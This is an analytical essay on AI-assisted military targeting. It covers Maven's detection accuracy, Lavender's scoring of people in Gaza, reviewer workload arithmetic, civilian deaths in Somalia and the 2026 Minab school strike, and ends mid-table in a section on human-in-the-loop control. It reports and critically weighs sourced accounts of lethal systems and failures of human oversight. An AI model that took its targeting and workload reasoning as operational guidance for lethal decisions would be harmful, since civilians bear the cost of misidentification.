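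Analysts often can't search every image. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Finding half the tanks with AI is a large gain when nobody would otherwise have looked at the images.

The tank figures also don't show how often the software mistakes a harmless vehicle for a tank, which matters more for civilians. Kraus gives one early indication from Somalia, where more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Accuracy also varied by location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle rather than yellow ground.

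Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, in remarks quoted by Air Force Times, that a separate Air Force targeting model was about 25% accurate in real conditions but gave a confidence score of 90%. He blamed the training data. A reviewer who used that score to decide which detections to check carefully would have checked the wrong ones.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's systems in Gaza are the most disputed example of inferring roles from data. In November 2023, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. His April 2024 article there on Lavender, which rates people, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

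By their account, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. Staff chose the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant. Changing that cutoff changed the number of suspects, which at one point reached 37,000.

The officers said that a check of several hundred names found about 90% were correct. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The real number could be higher, since checkers who relied on the same phone records as the software might have repeated its mistakes. Abraham's sources described Lavender flagging police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

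The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Vision of Humanity describes a similar procedure, in which analysts assessed the systems' reports and passed qualifying ones to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike.

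Accounts disagree most sharply about how long those examinations took. One of Abraham's sources, quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", and felt he added only a stamp of approval. Kahn and colleagues consider reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". Citing a later account by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

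The claim should therefore be treated as disputed. It comes from an officer describing his own work, which gives it some weight, but he was anonymous and may not have been typical. The military answered that analysts were required to conduct independent examinations, but that doesn't show how long each one lasted. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) presents approvals within seconds as an established fact, which goes further than the evidence.

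Both accounts could also be partly right. If commanders accepted a one-in-ten chance that a person was not a militant, an officer had little reason to spend an hour on each name, which would explain the short review.

### Twenty reviewers and a queue

The crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes because they thought an aircraft was about to attack. A staff reviewing nominations usually faces no such threat, but it can run short of time because software produces nominations faster than people can check them. The average time for each is:

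minutes per nomination = reviewers on duty × 1,440 / nominations per day

Having 20 reviewers on duty at all times provides 28,800 minutes of reviewing time a day, but it takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The last column therefore shows what happens if the whole team has only 20 people.

| Nominations per day | 20 reviewers always on duty | 20 reviewers in total, eight hours each |
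|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 5.8 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.9 minutes | 58 seconds |

These times assume that one person reviews each nomination and takes no breaks. If two people have to agree independently, the times halve.

If reviewers spend less time on each nomination as the number of nominations grows, the number of mistaken approvals can grow faster than the number of nominations. Suppose that 5% of nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones when unhurried and 20% when hurried. With 1,000 nominations and unhurried review, 50 are wrong and reviewers approve 10 of them. With 10,000 nominations and hurried review, 500 are wrong and reviewers approve 400 of them. Reviewers approve 40 times as many wrong nominations from ten times as many nominations, even though the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

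A commander can prevent this in ways that a ship's captain facing a missile cannot. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock can complete 960 a day, and the commander can leave the remaining targets waiting. Delay is much riskier when the target is a mobile launcher that may fire or drive off than when it is a warehouse.

Published target numbers need careful reading because people do not necessarily approve every target that software processes. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran part of Maven, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing" targets. Hehir's article uses a similar figure but describes it as an American aim of 1,000 strikes an hour.

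The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to Klare, or about 340 a day. If twenty reviewers had been on duty at all times, they would have had 84 minutes per target, less any time spent on nominations they rejected. The first day was much busier, with more than 1,000 targets, but staffs had probably prepared the files for many of them before the war. The strike count doesn't prove that review was hasty. Manson's reporting is more direct evidence. She told GZERO Media that the process was moving so fast that the ability to cross-check was eroding.

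Workload may not explain the short reviews of Lavender's targets either. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he reviewed dozens a day. At that speed, 60 targets take 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled his day, he had time to take longer. He apparently saw no point in doing so. Hiring more reviewers helps when they lack time, but not when their commanders have given them little to check.

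### The case that AI spares civilians

Supporters argue that people already make terrible targeting mistakes and that software could catch some of them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in it, but a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance to the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Another team member told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot he saw kill friendly forces in 2011. Kraus reports both claims, but neither man could test what software would have done, and both had worked on the project they were defending.

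*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) makes a more careful case, starting from an analysis of thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It looks for the specific ways each went wrong. In one, a pilot mistook the location of civilians and friendly forces for that of a reported threat, and attacked the wrong place. Software that compared his aim point with the threat's reported position might have warned him.

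With the same approach, a model could also detect people walking into the target area after a strike is approved, or flag a file whose latest photograph is several years old. Like the IFF check before a missile launch, these tools can only hold back a strike. But crews may come to rely on them as they do on the IFF check.

An article in *Lawfare* about the Minab strike argues that the United States already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and that the problem is its process for choosing targets. If so, the effect on civilians depends on whether the tools are used to protect them. Early in 2026, the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a *Politico* report cited by *Air Force Times*. With one assessor, CENTCOM would struggle to learn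 whether using AI reduced or increased civilian deaths.

Even software that makes each strike safer can increase the total harm:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

If AI halves civilian deaths per strike but leads commanders to order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. Some of the extra strikes may be militarily necessary or may shorten a war. But anyone who claims that AI reduces civilian harm has to specify whether they mean harm per strike or over the whole campaign.

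### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept published the fullest test so far of whether Maven made strikes safer. They compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Manson says Maven arrived there. The figures below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from those figures.

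| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher death rate per strike.

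That higher toll could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. The data are consistent with either a moderate increase in the risk of each strike or no increase.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI.

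The number of strikes was already rising too. The War Horse, which also used Airwars data, counts 19 strikes in 2016, when the Obama administration first broadened the grounds for them. If the two counts are comparable, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, so the annual number had more than doubled before Maven arrived. It then rose to an average of 76 or 77 a year. Later numbers varied more with who was president than with the use of Maven. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden, while Maven was spreading through the armed forces, and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term.

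It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven. Kraus writes that special operators there at first found it useless and disconnected it, but later found that it could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles. The troops may therefore have had no working AI for part of the "after" period. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the official who oversaw Maven's integration called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. That may help explain why the military tried such weak software there.

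The analysis shows no benefit from Maven in either the total toll or the toll per strike, which counts against a confident claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. The looser rules could still have masked a small benefit. The analysis also can't show that Maven killed civilians, and Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. Even if Maven didn't help in 2018, much better software might in 2026.

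Bot Mutiny notes that the article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was "critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply does not address the Somali figures. Official casualty counts are also too low to compare one period with another. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed allegations that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

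### Whether AI was used at all

A better test would compare strikes made with and without AI under the same rules and in the same area. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, and for at least one strike, the military says it can't tell whether Maven was involved.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

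When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true only if "no indication" means that nobody had kept a record. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they do not cover the technology used to choose targets.

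A good record would need to show how AI was used, not just whether it was. In al-Rawi's case, software might have found the car, linked it to a militia or suggested which aircraft should attack it. Only the first two uses would be relevant to whether the car was the right target. Investigators would need to know what the software displayed, which version produced it and what the reviewer changed.

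Keeping such a record looks feasible. According to Airwars, the agency that ran Maven's imagery work already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. Maven Smart System also takes a target from detection to strike order in one program, so it could save each step with the strike file. The record would let investigators compare strikes in which software proposed the target with those in which a person did, though it would not settle who was at fault.

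## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and American target records still listed it as a military site. Pentagon investigators have looked at how staff used AI to prepare the strike, a question that the military's records left open in Somalia and Iraq. But the Pentagon has not published their report, and most public information about it comes from anonymous officials.

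### Official statements and leaks

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In March President Trump said that Iran might have fired the missiles, because "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Some other nations do have them, but The New York Times (2026) pointed out that only the United States used them in this war. Officials later told Bloomberg that some people in the Pentagon had known within hours that the missiles were American, Hindustan Times reports. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty."

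The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. In September it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces had hit the school and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the mission can't prosecute anyone. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same report, which makes it hard to dismiss as an advocate for Tehran.

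The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It thought the United States was more than negligent in failing to update the target databases and confirm what the building was. It wrote that the United States had acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

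Because more than one missile hit the school, the UN mission concluded that the building was the "intended point of impact" and that no missile had gone astray. This rules out a guidance failure but is compatible with a misidentification, since planners who believe a building is part of a naval base also intend to hit it. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* goes further than the sentence it quotes, presenting it as a finding that the United States intended to hit a civilian target.

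The anonymous accounts published in the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, CNN and Bloomberg between March and October agree on most points. But the same few officials may have spoken to several of these outlets, in which case the agreement does little to corroborate the accounts.

### How many people died

| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim Taheri, Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
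| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| NPR, March 2026 | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Volker Türk, UN human rights chief, March 2026 | 168 | Not stated |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The two lowest counts are the most detailed. Taheri listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, one short of his total. The figures from NPR, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and the ambassador, in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, date from the early reporting, when counts are often wrong.

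Sources disagree on whether 168 is the total number of deaths or the number of children killed. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) uses it as the reported total of pupils, teachers, staff and others. Iranian officials quoted by The Jerusalem Post said 168 children were killed, and state media added 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Someone may have mistaken the total for a count of children. Bloomberg's figures, more than 150 dead and at least 123 children, match the mission's.

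### How a school stayed on the target list

By 2017, commercial satellite images showed the school walled off from the naval compound, with separate entrances, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters finding cited in Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

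An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the *Los Angeles Times* investigation, explains that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The analyst's note could therefore reach a targeting officer only if somebody copied it into the official database, and nobody did. Analysts looked at the building again several times in later years and left the old label in place.

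The same fault had appeared elsewhere. In the mid-2010s, target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing deficiencies in the system.

People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the *New York Times* that when the war began, officers at CENTCOM drew up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the data had been passed on, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

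The *Times* also reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared, so its age can't be the whole explanation. The pictures may have been too coarse to show the changes, or reviewers may have seen an odd layout and taken it for part of a base because the file labeled it as one. Semafor's sources said that a reviewer who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

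Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an account of Bloomberg's September reporting. Officials said that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. But the reviewers all began from the same classification, so a lawyer's approval added almost no evidence for the label beyond an intelligence officer's.

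### A thousand targets in a few days

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault. They said negotiations had collapsed shortly beforehand, which left staff only days to assess and approve targets when they would normally have had much longer.

If it takes half an hour to compare a recent photograph of a site with an old one and search for the site on the internet, twenty people working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in just over three days. There were probably more candidate targets than were struck, and the same staff had other duties. Even so, a basic check of every fixed site looks possible, though difficult.

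The planners also largely set the deadline themselves, because the building was not going to move and they could have left it for a later day. They can reasonably reply that an opening assault works best if it hits everything at once, before the enemy disperses, but that is a much weaker reason for including a building nobody had recently checked than for not postponing the whole attack.

Semafor's sources said that reviewers normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer analysis by computer-vision software. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that analysis here. American doctrine also provides for optional "target vetting", which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.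 CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but no public account establishes whether it ordered vetting for this one.

In July, CNN's sources gave a harsher account. Three described repeated warnings to recheck outdated target intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders disregarded the warnings for the sake of "expediency", and officials told CNN that this led directly to the strike. If they are right, the commanders knew that some of their data was too old to trust and chose to hurry when they could have taken the time to check it.

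That would also matter legally, because a staff that has been warned about old files has less excuse for not checking them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence amounted to a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### The missing civilian-harm review

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and then created about 166 posts to carry it out. Part of the work was to look for civilians and civilian buildings that targeting staff might have overlooked. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut most of these posts. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites NPR's finding that only one member of CENTCOM's ten-person team was left when the war began. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

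Again assuming half an hour per target, ten people could have screened 1,000 targets in just over six working days, while one person would have needed more than 60. The cut therefore made it feasible to screen only a sample of the list, when screening all of it had been just about feasible before.

It is less certain that a full team would have saved the school. Specialists who checked only the target database would have found a naval facility there, as everyone else did. They were valuable because they asked who lives, works or studies near the aim point, and checked sources that targeting officers did not. A business listing would have been enough to reveal the school. But if the team had received the target list a day before the attack, it would have had to choose which targets to examine, and it might not have prioritized a site confidently labeled as military.

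### Did Maven recommend the school?

Early suspicion fell on AI, partly because the strike came within days of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far American forces were using AI in Iran. Anonymous officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable.

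Semafor's sources, who included former military officials, said the same in more detail. The compound was a "deliberate" target, one chosen in advance by staff, and probably came from a list the United States had built over decades. At the time, the military used AI mostly to help with unknown or moving targets. They said people had missed the changes in the imagery or had not entered what they knew. Semafor added that AI would have been unlikely to make such an error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

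The first part of this account has held up well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a *Washington Post* report, also describes a site on the American target list and a probable intelligence error. The second part is speculation. Software that searched the web for every target might have found the school, but American forces were already using Maven Smart System, with Claude built into it, and the mistake still happened. An AI model given the same record with the same label could have repeated the error.

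Whether Maven recommended the site depends on what one means by recommending. Maven almost certainly did not discover the site, because people had classified the compound as military years earlier, but it may have moved the site up the list. *The Decoder* writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and the *Washington Post* reported that Maven was generating and prioritising targets for the operation. The number suggested is close to the number struck, but that does not establish that the school was among the suggestions, because the two lists may have differed and planners may have taken fixed sites straight from their existing war plans.

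*The New Indian Express* places Maven in the chain of events after the old classification and before the human reviews. It also says there is no evidence that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. It is still unknown whether the software ranked this building, displayed it because an officer had already selected it, or only helped match it with a missile. The system's logs could probably show which, if they record who or what first proposed the site for 28 February.

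### The alert that never came

In Bloomberg's September report, officials said that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, assuming that it would flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven gave no such warning about the school. This resembles an omission error, in which people miss a problem because a system does not alert them to it.

The absence of an alert is evidence that a target file is current only if the software would have flagged an outdated one. Suppose ten of 1,000 target files are badly out of date. If the software catches nine of them, staff can expect about one bad file among those without an alert. If the software has no such check, all ten remain. A file without an alert looks the same on screen in both cases, so staff who wrongly believe the software has the check underestimate the danger tenfold.

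The students in Skitka's experiment had good reason to expect an alert, because their aid alerted them to 94 of every 100 events. It is unclear whether CENTCOM's staff had a similar reason. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. On that view, the staff were expecting a warning that the company had never agreed to provide.

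After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target, a source told Bloomberg. This complicates the company's denial because it suggests that Maven lacked these checks in February and that engineers could build them within months, though it doesn't prove that leaving them out was a fault.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* offers a different explanation. It argues that platforms of this kind already have functions that flag the age of data and prompt staff to verify it, for instance with newer satellite images, and that if Maven was working from old data, somebody had failed to set it up properly. This claim is about such platforms in general and doesn't establish which functions CENTCOM's version had or who had switched them on. But if it is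 correct for Maven, the staff's expectation was reasonable and the fault was in how the system was configured.

Even with alerts switched on, the software might not have flagged this file. If it measured age from the last review rather than the last photograph, each review would have made the file seem more current, even if the label stayed the same. An alert for contradictions could have used the 2019 note, which conflicted with the label, but the note was in a tool that was not connected to the target database, and nobody has said publicly whether Maven could read it. Some targeting experts now propose an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would not depend on military records.

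The evidence for automation bias is suggestive but incomplete. The "some personnel" whom officials described to Bloomberg may not have included the people who reviewed the school. A reviewer who approved the strike also has an obvious motive to say that the software should have warned him. CNN's account points away from automation bias, because it says commanders dismissed warnings from people, and the lack of a software alert would not explain that.

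If Maven had no function for spotting old intelligence, "omission error" also slightly misdescribes what happened. The staff would have misunderstood what the system did, as the Patriot officer did when he ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire. Training staff to be more sceptical of alerts would not correct that. They would need to know which checks the software performed on each file and which they had to do themselves.

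### Who is to blame

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argued in April that the question of AI's involvement was a distraction. She wrote that AI can spread a bad record faster and make it seem more reliable than it is, and that adding a person to approve the result doesn't fix this. She thought the decisive fault was a badly designed process for choosing targets, in a department that had scrapped its own measures for reducing civilian harm. Those measures also served a military purpose. She cited research that attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification and found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

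The later leaks mostly support her. If staff relied on Maven to find old intelligence, that was a choice about process, and so was approving 1,000 targets in days with one civilian-harm specialist. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

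His second remark points to the weakness in her argument. The error predates the cuts under Hegseth, which removed a late chance to catch it. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, and the label stayed wrong from 2022 through 2024, when the policies Crootof praises were in force. Restoring the posts without connecting the databases would leave a small team searching by hand for mistakes that other analysts had already found.

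Palantir's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. A supplier can fairly say that it did not write the intelligence, but it still has some responsibility for telling users clearly what its product does not check, particularly when the product shows so many sources on one screen that users may assume it has compared them. No public document establishes what Palantir told CENTCOM.

Crootof also thinks the law deals poorly with such cases. In her view, only people who acted wilfully should face criminal liability, and international law does not guarantee compensation for victims of genuine accidents. She proposes a separate system to compensate them. The UN mission's finding of recklessness is hard to reconcile with the idea of an accident, and international courts have not agreed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

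### Two delayed reviews

After a strike, American forces normally assess the damage in three phases. In the first two, they check whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. These took less than a week for the Minab strike. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency studies all the available intelligence. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

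This delay came too late to contribute to the strike, but it may have made a similar one more likely. Officials said CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a few officers could read it while commanders were still ordering attacks on Iran. One source attributed the delay to the agency's inability to work alongside the separate investigation under an outside general. Another source said the motive was political. In June 2025 a third-phase assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

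CENTCOM received the outside general's findings in April. A defence official said more work was needed because the mistakes went back years. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, by October other officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff they meant to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

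That reply could also weaken one attempt to make the Pentagon share the report. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days after the investigation is complete, but the Pentagon decides when that is. The Senate's draft has its own disclosure language, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October.

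No release of the Minab report had been reported by early November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Wakes Up to a Nightmare After Election Disaster* reports that they are preparing to investigate Hegseth's time in office. Once the new Congress meets in January, their committees will be able to subpoena the report and the targeting records behind it.

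## What human control can and cannot prevent

Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab target before the strike, and none of them stopped it. A person made the final decision, but that alone doesn't establish whether the person had any real chance of catching the mistake. Reviewers control an engagement decision only if they have four things:

- time to check the case before the weapon fires
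- independent information, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the system or file under review
- the competence to recognise that something is wrong
- the authority to refuse, so that a refusal stops the attack

Bode and Watts give a similar list for air-defence crews. In their view, operators must understand the situation around them, how the system chooses targets and what its known weaknesses are. Operators must also be able to question the system's choices and abort an attack. Bode and Watts want states to write such conditions into international law.

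### When an approval adds no check

A review works as a check only if the reviewer refuses wrong targets more often than right ones:

odds that an approved target is wrong = odds before review × (share of wrong targets approved / share of right targets approved)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
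|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Refuses one in five at random | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Refuses 80% of wrong targets and 5% of right ones | 10 | About 902 | 1.1% |

A reviewer who rejects 200 nominations at random may look careful, but each approved target is as likely to be wrong as it would be without a review. The number of rejections is therefore poor evidence that a review works.

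Lacking any one of the four things can have this effect. Reviewers without time can only accept the label or guess. In Minab, the reviewers had little independent information because they all started from the same classification. The Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado had not learned to recognise false alarms. According to CNN, people who warned about old intelligence on Iran could not make senior commanders recheck it. These are matters of degree, though, and even a hurried reviewer may notice that the coordinates given for a barracks are in a lake.

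### The argument for a human in the loop

The usual case for human approval is that a person will catch what the machine gets wrong. It depends on five premises:

1. A person sees the case before the weapon fires.
2. If the target is wrong, something the person can see looks different.
3. The person notices the difference in time.
4. Having noticed it, the person refuses.
5. The refusal stops the weapon.

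If each of the five premises holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, reviewers stop 59% of wrongful engagements (0.9⁵). If the evidence looks different in only 20% of cases, and the other four premises still hold 90% of the time, they stop 13%. Raising that 20% to 40% would double the share stopped to 26%, whereas making any one of the other premises certain would raise it only to about 15%. A force therefore gains most by working on the premise that fails most often.

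Human control has failed in several ways in practice. In April 2003 a Patriot launcher fired on an American F/A-18 as soon as it became ready, before anyone had approved the shot. A misaligned radar gave the Iranian crew that shot down flight 752 a consistent but false picture. Men on the *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending when their displays showed it climbing. An Israeli officer who reviewed Lavender's targets said he added only a stamp of approval. During the *Gettysburg* shootdown, a lawyer noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, but the strike group's watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

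Even if all five premises held, they would show only that people remove some of the machine's errors. People also add errors, so the argument must compare outcomes with and without them. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives an example of a task better left to the machine. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. She concludes that a human in the loop can give "a false sense of security".

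The example is a good counterexample to the claim that human control is always safer, but it is less useful as a guide to identification. Carrier launches repeat under nearly the same conditions, and engineers learn at once whether the computer set the right angle. Air-defence crews rarely see the same ambiguous track twice, and if an aircraft flies on, nobody may ever learn what its crew intended.

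### Evidence from air-defence crews

Bode and Watts argue that the premises fail together as automation grows. As software took over more of the detecting, tracking and selecting of targets, operators went from controlling the system to supervising it, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They have almost nothing to do for most of a shift, and then they have seconds to judge whether the software has made a mistake in a task it nearly always performs correctly. Bode and Watts write that such operators are unintentionally "set up to fail", and that stringent training is necessary but can't solve the whole problem.

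Their catalogue covers 28 systems, but the detailed evidence about operators comes from four systems involved in shootdowns. That evidence can show how human control fails but not how often, because a sample of disasters leaves out every aircraft that a crew correctly let pass. The captain of the *Sides*, for example, judged flight 655 harmless and went back to other work, a decision nobody would have investigated if another ship had not fired.

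They also think that control at the moment of use matters more than control at earlier stages such as design. That is hard to apply to a gun like Phalanx, which has to fire faster than a person can judge, so the useful human decision is when and where to switch on automatic mode. For a strike on a building, the decisive moment may come years earlier, when an analyst either updates the building's file or fails to.

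Hawley complained that Patriot crews had learned little beyond drills. Kahn and colleagues quote a blunt version of this complaint, that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". This is true of a crew that approves whatever the software proposes, since the system hits the same targets in either mode. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track.

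The claim is too simple. If the crew freezes, a weapon in semi-automatic mode holds fire, while one in automatic mode can still fire. More training of the same kind also would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they did what their drills had taught them.

An army could test whether its crews catch wrong target labels by putting some into an exercise and comparing how often a crew refuses them with how often it refuses correct ones. If the two rates are the same, the crew's approval delays firing without protecting against wrong labels.

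### The Army, the Navy and similar machines

The main reply to this pessimism is that human review can work if an organisation is set up to support it. Kahn and colleagues support this claim by comparing how the US Army runs Patriot with how the US Navy runs Aegis. Both systems can identify a track, rank threats and fire without human action, and both let a person stop the shot.

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
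|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in official guidance from 2002 | Decisions by the crew |
| Identification | By an operator, or by software in one automatic mode | By several qualified sailors, even when the system is in an autonomous mode; software rules can take over parts of the task |
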